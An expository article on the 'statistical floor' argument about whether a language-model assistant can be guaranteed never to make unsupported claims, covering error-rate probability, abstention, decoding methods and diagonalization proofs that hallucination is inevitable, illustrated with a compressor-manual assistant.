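# Can a text generator be guaranteed never to make an unsupported claim? The statistical floor argument

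## What would it mean to guarantee that a generator never makes an unsupported claim?

According to the statistical floor argument, nobody can guarantee that a text generator, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never make a claim that its evidence does not support. The generator has some chance of making such a claim. If that chance stays at any fixed level above zero while inputs keep arriving, the generator will eventually make an unsupported claim, however rare such claims are.

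A "floor" here is a lower bound above zero on an error rate, valid under stated assumptions. Most of the technical work concerns this floor. Whether real systems have one is a separate question from whether the three sentences are consistent with each other.

People want this guarantee for practical reasons. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after submitting research that contained court cases a language model had made up. The problem persisted in later models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, when asked "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025, gave three different wrong expansions, and none replied that it did not know.

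### The terms

Suppose a firm that services industrial air compressors gives its technicians an assistant that answers questions from a single 200-page equipment manual, which never changes. The seller promises that the assistant will never make a claim the manual does not support. The main terms in that promise, "never," "claim" and "support," all need definitions.

The generator is whatever returns text for an input. In this case it is the whole assistant, including the language model, the step that looks up pages, and any check on the draft answer.

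A claim is one statement in an output that a reader can judge separately. "Change the oil every 500 hours and use grade 46" contains two. The number of errors counted depends on how finely the text is divided. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) score errors in two ways. For long encyclopedic answers, they have a model split the text into small claims and calculate the share that the reference text supports. For answers written from supplied documents, they fail the whole response if human annotators marked even one unsupported passage. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 90% by the first method and fails by the second. A guarantee of no unsupported claims means the same thing under both methods, but the meaning of a guaranteed error rate depends on which one is used.

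"Unsupported" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the evidence set, which is the text or data used to judge whether a claim is supported. For the assistant, the evidence set is the 200 pages. For a chatbot given no documents, the usual choice is its training data, which is vast and which outsiders can rarely inspect.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a workable test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement is attributable to a set of passages if an ordinary hearer would, at some chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to these passages, ...", with the statement filled in. An output is grounded when the evidence set supports every claim in it. The attribution test allows for inference, so if the manual calls for an oil change every 500 hours, it supports the claim that 2,000 hours take four changes.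 Some cases are less clear. One of the paper's examples adds the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, which a reader can accept only by already knowing that those three films make up the trilogy. The paper's trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement, which is good for this kind of task, but they were not unanimous. A guarantee about support therefore needs a rule for the cases on which careful readers differ.

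Abstention is an output that makes no claim about the question, such as "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, uses the word more broadly to include partial cases like "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". These partial cases cannot count as abstention for the purposes of a guarantee, because the second half of that sentence makes a claim. Even "the manual does not cover this" is a claim about the manual, and it is false if the manual does cover the question.

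Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer and not an abstention. The error rate is the probability of an erroneous output over a stated distribution of inputs, that is, over a stated mix of what people ask and how often. In the notation of Kalai and colleagues, with μ(c) for the probability that prompt c arrives and p(r | c) for the probability that the model returns response r to it,

err = Σ μ(c) × p(r | c),

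where the sum runs over every pair of a prompt and an erroneous response to it. They count an abstention as valid, so it adds nothing to the sum.

The error rate in that formula depends heavily on μ, the distribution of questions. Say the assistant never errs on questions the manual covers and makes something up on half of the rest. If 1% of one firm's questions fall outside the manual, the error rate is 0.5%. At another firm with the same assistant and manual, where 20% fall outside, the error rate is 10%.

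An error rate also depends on whether errors are divided by all questions or only by those that got an answer, and the two figures can move differently. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which answers from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to release and which to replace with "I don't know". On a set of trivia questions, it raised coverage, the share of questions answered, from 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter to 30.9%, and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Multiplying coverage by error rate shows that the share of all questions answered wrongly barely changed, from about 4.6% to about 4.5%. (An error here is a mismatch with the reference answer, so these rates don't directly measure whether claims were supported.) A system that always abstains has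 zero coverage and an undefined error rate among released answers, yet it satisfies any guarantee against unsupported claims, so a guarantee that leaves out coverage is worth little.

### How a language model produces text

Kalai and Vempala describe a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. In practice the model works through the sequence one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

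p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

The system generates text by picking a next token according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. After "Change the oil every", the assistant's model might give "500" a probability of 0.93, "250" a probability of 0.05 and "1,000" a probability of 0.01, with the remainder spread over the rest of its vocabulary. If the system draws at random from that distribution, about one answer in twenty will contain 250. If it always picks the most likely token, it will produce 500 every time. This removes the randomness, but the system will be wrong every time on any question where the most likely continuation is wrong.

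Three more terms describe where the probabilities come from. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give higher probability to the words that actually come next in a very large body of text. In post-training, they refine the pretrained model, often to reduce falsehoods, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. In retrieval, which happens when someone uses the system, a search step fetches passages, such as the manual's three pages on lubrication, and places them in the model's input before the question. The passages shift the probabilities, usually by a lot, towards their content. The model still generates text by the same token-by-token procedure, and what it learned in pretraining still affects the output.

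The shortest version of the floor argument is that a model that gives every string some positive probability must give some to false strings. Kalai and Vempala, who call this kind of model common, mention the point only briefly, because falsehoods will be rare if their probability is small enough, and the paper is concerned with explaining the rate. But a guarantee that the model never produces a falsehood requires that probability to be zero.

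### Support and truth

Researchers often call an unsupported statement a hallucination, but they also use that word for a plausible falsehood. These differ because a claim can be supported but false, or unsupported but true. The table gives one invented example of each combination for the compressor manual.

| | True of the machine | False of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The manual supports the claim | "Change the oil every 500 hours." The manual gives this interval, and it is correct. | "Tighten the cover bolts to 90 newton metres." The manual says so, but it is a misprint for 60. |
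| The manual does not support the claim | "The compressor weighs 310 kilograms." The manual gives no weight, and the figure is a lucky guess. | "Fault code 47 means a blocked filter." The manual lists no code 47, and on the machine it signals an overheated motor. |

The misprint shows that a guarantee of grounding does little to ensure that answers are true. A perfectly grounded assistant repeats the manual's figure of 90 newton metres, and a technician damages a bolt. Suppose instead that the model learned the right figure in pretraining and answers 60. That answer is true and useful, but it breaks the guarantee because the manual contradicts it. *Unsupported* therefore covers claims the evidence contradicts as well as claims it doesn't address. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which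 is correct but unfaithful to the source.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, that truth and support should be kept separate because they are judged against different references. Judging truth requires some authority outside the system, while support can be judged from the system's training data or input alone. Their examples, drawn from ordinary chatbot use, fill the cells of the table where the two standards disagree. In one, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false after the Paris games of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the other, a model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris". They count this as a hallucination, though it may be factual.

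Some researchers draw the line elsewhere, and the disagreement matters here because the best-known theorems behind the floor argument are about false claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, assumes that the training data contain no errors. Data that contain only truths cannot support a false claim, so every false claim is also unsupported, and a floor on the rate of false claims is also a floor on the rate of unsupported ones. The true rate of unsupported claims could be higher, because it also includes lucky guesses. This reasoning fails once the evidence contains a mistake. With the misprint in the manual, some of the assistant's false claims have good support, so a floor on the rate of false claims is no longer necessarily a floor on the rate of unsupported ones.

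### Four promises

"The assistant never makes an unsupported claim" can mean at least four things, and a vendor that claims its product guarantees grounding may mean any of them.

1. Every input: the assistant makes no unsupported claim on any input that anyone could type.
2. Probability one: given the inputs that technicians actually send, and given any randomness in the generator, the probability of an unsupported claim is exactly zero.
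3. Bounded rate: the probability is below a stated number, say one answer in 1,000, over a stated distribution of inputs.
4. Past test: in a test that someone has already run, the assistant made unsupported claims at a certain rate, possibly zero.

The strongest promise covers every input, including misspelled questions, questions about other machines, and text written to trip the assistant up. No number of good outputs can prove it, because a single bad one would refute it. A simple system could still keep this promise. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. It is difficult to keep the promise with a system that people would still recognise as a general text generator.

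The probability-one promise is slightly weaker than the every-input promise. Suppose the assistant invents things only when someone writes to it in Latin, and no technician ever will. It keeps the probability-one promise even though it breaks the every-input promise. If every possible input has some chance of arriving, however slim, the two promises are equivalent.

A guarantee can also allow errors but limit their rate. Such a guarantee is meaningful only if it specifies the distribution of questions and whether the rate is measured over all questions or only the answered ones. Terven and colleagues mention conformal abstention, one of the statistical methods for making such guarantees. It can limit the probability of releasing a wrong answer, provided that new questions resemble, in a precise statistical sense, the ones used to set the threshold for abstaining.

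A past test supports a promise about future outputs only if we assume that future inputs will be like the tested ones. That assumption can fail badly. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's model o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. They also note that models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries. Neither result could be predicted from the other. A more direct example is an answer selector that Terven and colleagues trained on one collection of trivia questions. It did well on that collection, but on a second one it did worse than a system that always abstains, under a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones.

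The floor argument rules out the every-input promise and the probability-one promise, since both require an error probability of exactly zero. It does not in itself rule out a bounded rate or a past test, although a theorem that puts a number on the floor would rule out any bounded rate below that number. The argument works only if the error probability is above zero, which is far from obvious for an assistant with a fixed manual. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no clear statistical reason why a model must fabricate when it has the source document.

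## Does a nonzero error rate make an unsupported claim certain sooner or later?

Suppose the compressor assistant does have some small chance of making an unsupported claim each time it answers. The step from there to "it will certainly make one eventually" is short, but it rests on more assumptions than people usually state. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Every error is an unsupported claim.
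2. On the questions that users actually ask, each answer has a probability ε of containing an error, and ε is greater than zero.
3. The answers are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely.
4. ε stays the same over time.
5. The assistant goes on answering without limit.
6. Therefore the probability that it never makes an unsupported claim is zero.

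### The repeated-trials formula

A single answer is free of error with probability 1 − ε. Independent probabilities multiply, so n answers are all free of error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and

P(at least one error in n answers) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Because 1 − ε is less than 1, multiplying it by itself repeatedly brings the product arbitrarily close to zero, so the chance of at least one error approaches 1.

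At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5% after 1,000 answers, 63% after 10,000 and 99.995% after 100,000. The chance after 10,000 answers is below 100% because errors are not evenly spaced, so some runs of 10,000 contain two or three errors and others contain none. The expected number of errors is the number of answers times the error rate, n × ε, or 100 in a million answers.

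The probability of at least one unsupported claim stays below 1 for any finite number of answers. An endless run of good answers is conceivable, just as a fair coin could conceivably land heads forever, but its probability is zero. In the conclusion, "certain" means that an unsupported claim has probability 1 of occurring in an endless run of answers.

If even one answer has a nonzero chance of containing an unsupported claim, the generator can't be guaranteed with probability one never to make such a claim. Over a long run of answers, it will eventually make one.

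The formula does not need every question to carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability pᵢ of producing a bad output and calculate the chance of at least one as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose 99 of every 100 questions technicians ask carry no risk of an unsupported answer and the remaining one carries a 1% risk. The average risk is 1 in 10,000, and if questions arrive at random from that mix, all the figures above still hold. Jones and colleagues note that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. They also note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a failure that never appears in testing can still appear in use.

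### The same formula applied to tokens

A better-known version of this calculation counts tokens within one answer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used it to argue that generating text token by token is a dead end for language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

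Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. He proposes testing them by checking whether an error model that allows recovery fits the data better. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors concentrate at a few decision points, so if a task has a limited number of them, accuracy stops falling as the output gets longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that a token goes wrong once the model's internal error passes a threshold. It predicts that accuracy stays near 100% on simple tasks before falling as a power law, which is slower than exponential decay.

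These objections weaken LeCun's conclusion about long answers much more than they weaken the floor argument. They concern how the error rate per answer grows with length, whereas the floor argument takes that rate as given. If the assistant tells a technician to change the oil every 250 hours and corrects itself two sentences later, the answer as a whole may be acceptable, but it still contains an unsupported claim. Recovery helps here only if the system removes the claim before the technician sees it.

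### Errors that are not unsupported claims

Other assumptions of the argument can also fail. One is that every error is an unsupported claim. Many accuracy scores count any response other than the right answer as an error, including "I don't know". An assistant that abstains on one question in 10,000 and answers the rest correctly has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 by such a score, but it can run forever without making an unsupported claim.

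A text generator can have a "hallucination probability" above zero while its probability of making an unsupported claim is exactly zero. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any output outside the set of acceptable outputs for that input. One of its proofs uses a deliberately trivial program, the Rote Memorizer, which stores question-and-answer pairs from error-free training data and returns an empty string for any question it has not stored. If an empty string is not an acceptable output for that question, returning one counts as a hallucination. But an empty string contains no claim, and everything else the program returns is copied word for word from its training data.

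An error can also be a claim that is false but supported by its source. If an assistant's only errors are misprints copied from the manual, it never makes an unsupported claim.

Defining ε from the start as the probability of an unsupported claim avoids both problems. But the evidence that ε is above zero must then also be about unsupported claims, so a published accuracy figure is not enough.

### Bad inputs that never arrive

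Suppose the assistant always picks the most likely token and its one flaw is that it makes up a meaning for fault code 47, which the manual does not list. The flaw is deterministic, but when or whether someone asks about code 47 is random. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that engineers use probabilities even for design faults because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next occur. If no technician ever asks about code 47, the error probability in use is zero and the assistant never errs, although the flaw is still there.

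Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) note in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that the probability of failure in safety-critical software also depends on how often each kind of demand arises.

This defense is much more convincing when the seller controls the inputs. If technicians choose from a menu of 300 fixed questions, the seller can read all 300 answers and remove the unsupported ones. With a free text box, the seller would have to claim that nobody will ever type a question that produces an unsupported claim. If there is even a one in a billion chance of such a question each time, ε is above zero again.

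### Answers that depend on one another

Suppose a workshop screen sends the assistant the same question every morning, and the assistant again always picks the most likely token. Someone chose the question at random from a large pool in which the assistant gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, so the chance of an error on the first morning is 1 in 10,000. If the first answer is right, all the later ones are too, so the chance of at least one error in 10,000 mornings is still 1 in 10,000, rather than the 63% the formula would give.

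The expected number of errors in a million answers is still 100, because expected values add whether or not events are independent. But here that average comes from a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of no errors and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million errors. In general, if each answer has an error probability of ε, the chance of at least one error in n answers can be as low as ε or as high as n × ε (capped at 1), depending on how the errors are related.

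A similar mistake is to treat doubt about whether a system ever errs as an error rate. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that software without faults never fails, so a program with a 90% probability of having no faults has at least a 90% probability of never failing, however long it runs. Their example is a system that must handle 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. An engineer could be 90% sure that it will handle them all by showing either that the probability of failure per demand is at most about 1 in 100,000 or that the program is 90% likely to have no faults.

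The difference between these two kinds of evidence can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a program is faulty, and a faulty program fails on 1% of uses. The overall chance of failure on the first use is 0.1%. Putting 0.1% into the repeated-trials formula gives a 99.995% chance of failure within 10,000 uses. The correct figure is 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the program has no fault and will never fail. Uncertainty about whether a system is free of errors is therefore not enough to support the floor argument.

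The argument can do without independence if it has a different premise in its place: given that no error has occurred so far, the next answer still has at least an ε chance of containing one. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for these conditional probabilities. The chance of no error in n answers is exactly

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

which is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ if every h is at least ε. Errors can then cluster on bad days or follow one another in bursts without affecting the conclusion. The workshop screen does not meet this condition, because one correct answer brings the risk on all later mornings to zero. An assistant that keeps receiving new questions probably does meet it, provided that some of those questions are risky and past success does not rule them out.

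### An error rate that falls over time

Vendors correct their systems, so the error rate ε may shrink. If it shrinks fast enough, an error is no longer certain, even if ε never reaches zero.

Let answer number n have an error probability of 1/n², starting from n = 2 so that the first value is ¼ and not 1. The next values are 1/9 and 1/16. Assume that the answers are independent. The chance that answer n is free of error is

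1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)(n + 1) / n².

Multiplying these from n = 2 up to some last answer N gives

(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4) × … × (N − 1)(N + 1)/(N × N).

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + 1)/(2N). This is 0.75 for N = 2, 0.55 for N = 10 and 0.505 for N = 100, and it approaches ½ as N grows. The assistant has a chance of error on every answer, yet the probability that it never makes one is exactly ½. Over an unlimited number of answers, the expected number of errors is about 0.64.

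A shrinking rate is not enough by itself. If the error probability is 1/n, the chance of no error up to answer N is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

which goes to zero. An error is certain in this case, even though the rate falls towards zero, and the first million answers contain about 13 errors on average. For independent answers, none of which is certain to be wrong, the result depends on the sum of all the error probabilities. If the sum is finite, there is some chance of never erring. If it grows without limit, an error is certain.

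In the eighteenth century, David Hume similarly argued that doubts about our reasoning, and doubts about those doubts, must eventually destroy any belief, because "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum". Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, describe the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply that a product of numbers below one can stay above zero if the numbers approach one. They think this reply misses Hume's main mistake, which was to treat the probability of a belief as a product. They say it is a sum, because a belief can still be true when the judgement supporting it is false. The chance of an error-free record is a product, however, so Quine's reply does apply to the floor argument.

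Real corrections are unlikely to follow such a path. If the vendor fixes mistakes only when technicians report them, ε stays the same until the first mistake, which still arrives with probability one. To avoid it, the vendor has to keep finding improvements by other means, such as internal testing, without introducing new faults. The error rate also has to fall very quickly. On the 1/n² schedule, it must be one in a million by the thousandth answer and one in a trillion by the millionth. The example shows that the conclusion needs a premise about the error rate over time, but it gives a vendor little reason to expect a perfect record.

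### Sometimes and often

A system with a 5% error rate and one with a rate of one in a trillion are both certain to make an unsupported claim eventually if the rate persists and the questions keep coming, but they are very different to use. The table below shows how long it takes for an error to become more likely than not, for a firm that asks 1,000 questions a day and for a public chatbot that answers a billion a day. It assumes independent answers and a constant error rate.

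| Error rate | Expected errors in a million answers | Answers until an error is more likely than not | At 1,000 answers a day | At a billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 14 | 20 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 6,900 | A week | Under a second |
| 1 in a million | 1 | About 693,000 | 1.9 years | A minute |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | About 693 billion | 1.9 million years | 1.9 years |

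The last row depends on the premise that answering never stops, but the firm will scrap its compressors long before 1.9 million years pass. Over a working life of 100,000 questions at that error rate, the firm's chance of ever seeing an unsupported claim is about one in ten million.

Suzuki and colleagues also distinguish whether failures exist from how often they occur. They accept a theorem that, for some definitions of a correct answer, every language model fails on infinitely many inputs, but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of meeting such an input arbitrarily small. The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose a question has i words with probability (½)ⁱ and the model fails on every question longer than 30 words. It fails on infinitely many questions, but they make up only about one in a billion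 of those it receives.

Their theorem shows that a low error rate is possible in principle, but it provides little information about the rates of existing systems. The proof requires the Rote Memorizer to have seen nearly every question short enough to be likely. With only 26 letters and a space, about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters are possible. They also treat a language model as a fixed map from each input to one output, which leaves out errors from random sampling. Their result makes the probability of an error as small as desired but not zero, so it does not support a promise of "never".

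Suzuki and colleagues argue that such small probabilities are negligible in practice, citing information theory, where engineers routinely accept a vanishing chance of losing data. They acknowledge that this can depend on the domain. Even in civil aviation, a demanding domain, the standard is a very low rate. Strigini and Povyakalo describe the requirement that catastrophic failures due to a piece of equipment should not be expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Regulators usually express this as a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight-hour. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, that rate allows about a 5% chance of one such failure.

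For most users, the difference between a very low error rate and zero does not matter. If the rate is one in a million, a technician who asks 1,000 questions a year for ten years has a 1% chance of ever receiving an unsupported claim. One misprint on a page that technicians often consult would be a bigger danger. The difference between one in a million and one in twenty does matter to this technician, but the floor argument does not show which of these rates a generator has.

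The difference does matter when someone has promised "never" and one exception counts as a breach, as it might in a contract. It can also matter to a vendor whose users together ask billions of questions, even if few of them ever see an error. And it matters when someone is trying to make the assistant fail. The rates in the table apply to the usual mix of questions, but that person can search for the one bad question in a billion and ask it repeatedly, and a deterministic assistant will fail every time.

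### Where the nonzero rate comes from

The calculation does not show that ε is above zero. If ε is zero, (1 − ε)ⁿ equals 1 for every n, and the assistant never errs. The conclusion that an error will eventually occur therefore applies only to systems and inputs for which someone has separately shown a persistent risk.

The possibility of malfunction may keep any physical machine's error rate above zero, but this applies equally to a pocket calculator and gives no reason to distrust text generators in particular. Kalai and Vempala offer a more specific reason. A model that gives every string some positive probability has a nonzero error rate when it samples freely from its whole distribution. This reasoning does not establish a nonzero rate for an assistant that always picks the most likely token, since a string with positive probability may then never appear. Kalai and Vempala also have a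 much stronger result, a lower bound on the rate for certain kinds of facts, but they warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

An observed error is more direct evidence of a nonzero error rate. If the assistant made an unsupported claim in answer to a question, its error probability on that question was above zero, at least until someone changed the system. A test with no errors does not show that the rate is zero, because a small enough rate will usually produce no errors in a short test.

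*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) makes the broadest claim. It uses computability theory to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination from any language model a computer can run, which would include every system a vendor could sell. Its theorem shows that for each model there is some definition of the correct answers under which the model fails. To conclude from this that ε is above zero for the compressor assistant, someone would have to show that the assistant fails on the technicians' questions when the manual defines the correct answers, and that it fails by making unsupported claims rather than by abstaining.

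## Must every generator err on some inputs?

Researchers have offered three general reasons to think every language model has some chance of making an unsupported claim. Models give some probability to every string, no computable model can match every possible set of correct answers, and a model with limited memory cannot distinguish all the facts it has seen from similar claims it hasn't. Each argument depends on its own assumptions, and there are simple generators to which none of the three applies.

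### Some probability for every string

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of token i. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole string is a product of such numbers, so false strings also have some chance of appearing, as Kalai and Vempala observe.

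If the system draws its tokens from these probabilities unchanged, the argument is sound and proves more than the premise needs. Every question carries some risk of an unsupported answer, including those the model almost always gets right. Because inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the smallest of these risks is also above zero. Each answer uses fresh random draws, so over an endless run an unsupported claim is certain, whatever the technicians ask.

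That smallest risk could be extremely low, however. If a particular false answer takes ten tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 1 in 10⁶⁰. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day would take about 10⁵¹ days, on average, to produce it. But there are many possible false answers, and the total risk is the sum of their probabilities, which can't be calculated from the softmax formula alone.

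Many systems also change the probabilities before choosing a token. After "Change the oil every", the compressor assistant assigns a probability of 0.93 to "500", 0.05 to "250" and 0.01 to "1,000" as the next token.

- Greedy decoding is the name for always taking the most likely token, here "500".
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales them. With k = 2, the chance of "1,000" drops to zero and the chance of "250" rises from 5% to 5.1%.
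- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 90%, only "500" remains.
- Constrained decoding allows only continuations that fit a list or a grammar, such as the intervals in the manual's maintenance table, and gives everything else a probability of zero.

Suzuki and colleagues mention another method, beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one.

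All these methods give many strings a probability of exactly zero, so the softmax no longer implies that an unsupported claim is possible. But the system can still make one. An assistant that can only give intervals from the manual may give the air filter's interval when a technician asks about the oil. To show that such a system never errs, someone would have to check that, for each question, every answer it can still produce is supported.

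### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, seeks a conclusion that holds however a system picks its tokens. The paper treats a model as a computable function, a program that accepts any string and always stops with an output. A "ground truth" function f gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

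The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It goes as follows:

1. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Take any collection of models that a program could list one by one. All current language models belong to such a collection, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
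3. Include every version of each model, after no training examples, after one, after two and so on, and number all these versions in a single list.
4. Draw a table with a row for each version, a column for each input, and the version's output in each cell.
5. Go down the diagonal. Define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than version 0's output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than version 1's output, and so on.

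Every version is now wrong about at least one input, because version i is wrong about sᵢ. The table below shows the construction for three versions and three questions, using the rule "add one to the number on the diagonal".

| | Hours between oil changes | Bolt torque (newton metres) | Working pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **500** | 60 | 8 |
| Version 1 | 501 | **90** | 8 |
| Version 2 | 501 | 91 | **10** |
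| "Correct" answer | 501 | 91 | 11 |

Version 2 gets the first two questions right and the third wrong. The "correct" oil interval is 501 hours only because version 0 returned 500, not because of anything about the compressor.

A small change makes every version wrong on infinitely many inputs. If the correct answer to sᵢ differs from the outputs of versions 0 to i, then version k is wrong about s_k and every input after it. The paper then applies the same construction to one model at a time, so for any computable model there is some ground truth that it never fully learns, however long it trains.

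*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the proof, acknowledges that the argument assumes a ground truth defined outside the listed models. The function f is computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* applies its theorem to actual systems on the grounds that the formal world is part of the real one. This is reasonable for a model sold as a general problem solver, if "general" means that it should match any computable function. But the compressor assistant has to match only one set of answers, drawn from 200 fixed pages, and the construction doesn't show that it must fail on those.

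The paper also describes ordinary tasks that any model with such limits on its running time must sometimes fail. One is to list every string of length n made from two characters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50, so any such model fails once n is large enough. But a model can fail without making an unsupported claim, for example by printing the first hundred strings and stating that the list is incomplete.

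### What the diagonal proof assumes

The original proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, but real questions rarely do. For example, "every 500 hours" and "after each 500 hours of running" can both be right. Bowen Xu (2025) makes this objection in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, but later versions of the proof avoid it. Suzuki and colleagues prove the result with a set of acceptable outputs for each input. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the result to models that return probabilities. In that version, the correct answers at each point on the diagonal are everything except the model's most probable output, so even gibberish counts as correct.

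The proof counts abstention as an error, which is a more serious problem for the floor argument. If version 5 returns "I don't know" for s₅, the construction makes some other string correct. *Hallucination is Inevitable* partly concedes the point, accepting that a model that never answers never hallucinates and that a model may refuse any number of questions. But once the model answers a question from outside its training data, the diagonal step can make that answer wrong in some formal world.

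This is true, but for a single finished model the proof needs no infinite table. One can pick a new question, look at the model's answer and declare a different answer correct. This shows that past examples never logically settle a new case, which is the philosophical problem of induction. It doesn't show that the model's answer is wrong in the actual world, or that the evidence fails to support it.

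The proof also requires infinitely many inputs. If there were finitely many, a model could see them all in training and memorise the answers. Xu points out that real inputs and outputs have limited lengths, so there are finitely many cases and enough data could in theory remove every error. But there are so many possible inputs that this is about as remote from practice as the theorem.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model learns about f only from examples of inputs and correct outputs. *Hallucination is Inevitable* calls its theorem for individual models "inapplicable" when a system also gets information from search engines, databases or other external sources. The compressor assistant looks up pages of the manual, so by the paper's own account the theorem does not cover it.

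### The diagonal argument with abstention allowed

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies computability theory to programs that can abstain. Each program must stop on every question with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and only a wrong "Yes" or "No" counts as a hallucination. A program that always abstains never hallucinates, so Imamura asks how many questions an error-free program can answer.

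His example is a formal theory of arithmetic, a fixed set of axioms from which one can prove or refute statements about whole numbers. Let A be the statements that the axioms prove and B the statements they refute. If a program answered "Yes" to everything in A and "No" to everything in B, the statements that got a "Yes" would form a computable set containing all of A and none of B. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists for theories to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. An error-free program must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

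A generator can avoid errors entirely, but it then cannot answer every question. For example, a program can search for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and answer when it finds either. If it abstains after an hour without a result, it always stops and, provided the axioms are consistent, never gives an answer that contradicts them. A longer time limit lets it answer more questions, but no fixed limit lets it answer all the questions that the axioms settle.

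The obstacle disappears in simpler subjects. Imamura notes that an algorithm can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. *Hallucination is Inevitable* lists Presburger arithmetic among its hard tasks because the time any such algorithm needs grows extremely fast with the length of the statement. A practical system would run out of time on long statements, but it could abstain on those too.

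### How likely the errors are

Suzuki and colleagues reply to the diagonal argument with their result that enough good training data can make errors arbitrarily rare. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument cannot explain them.

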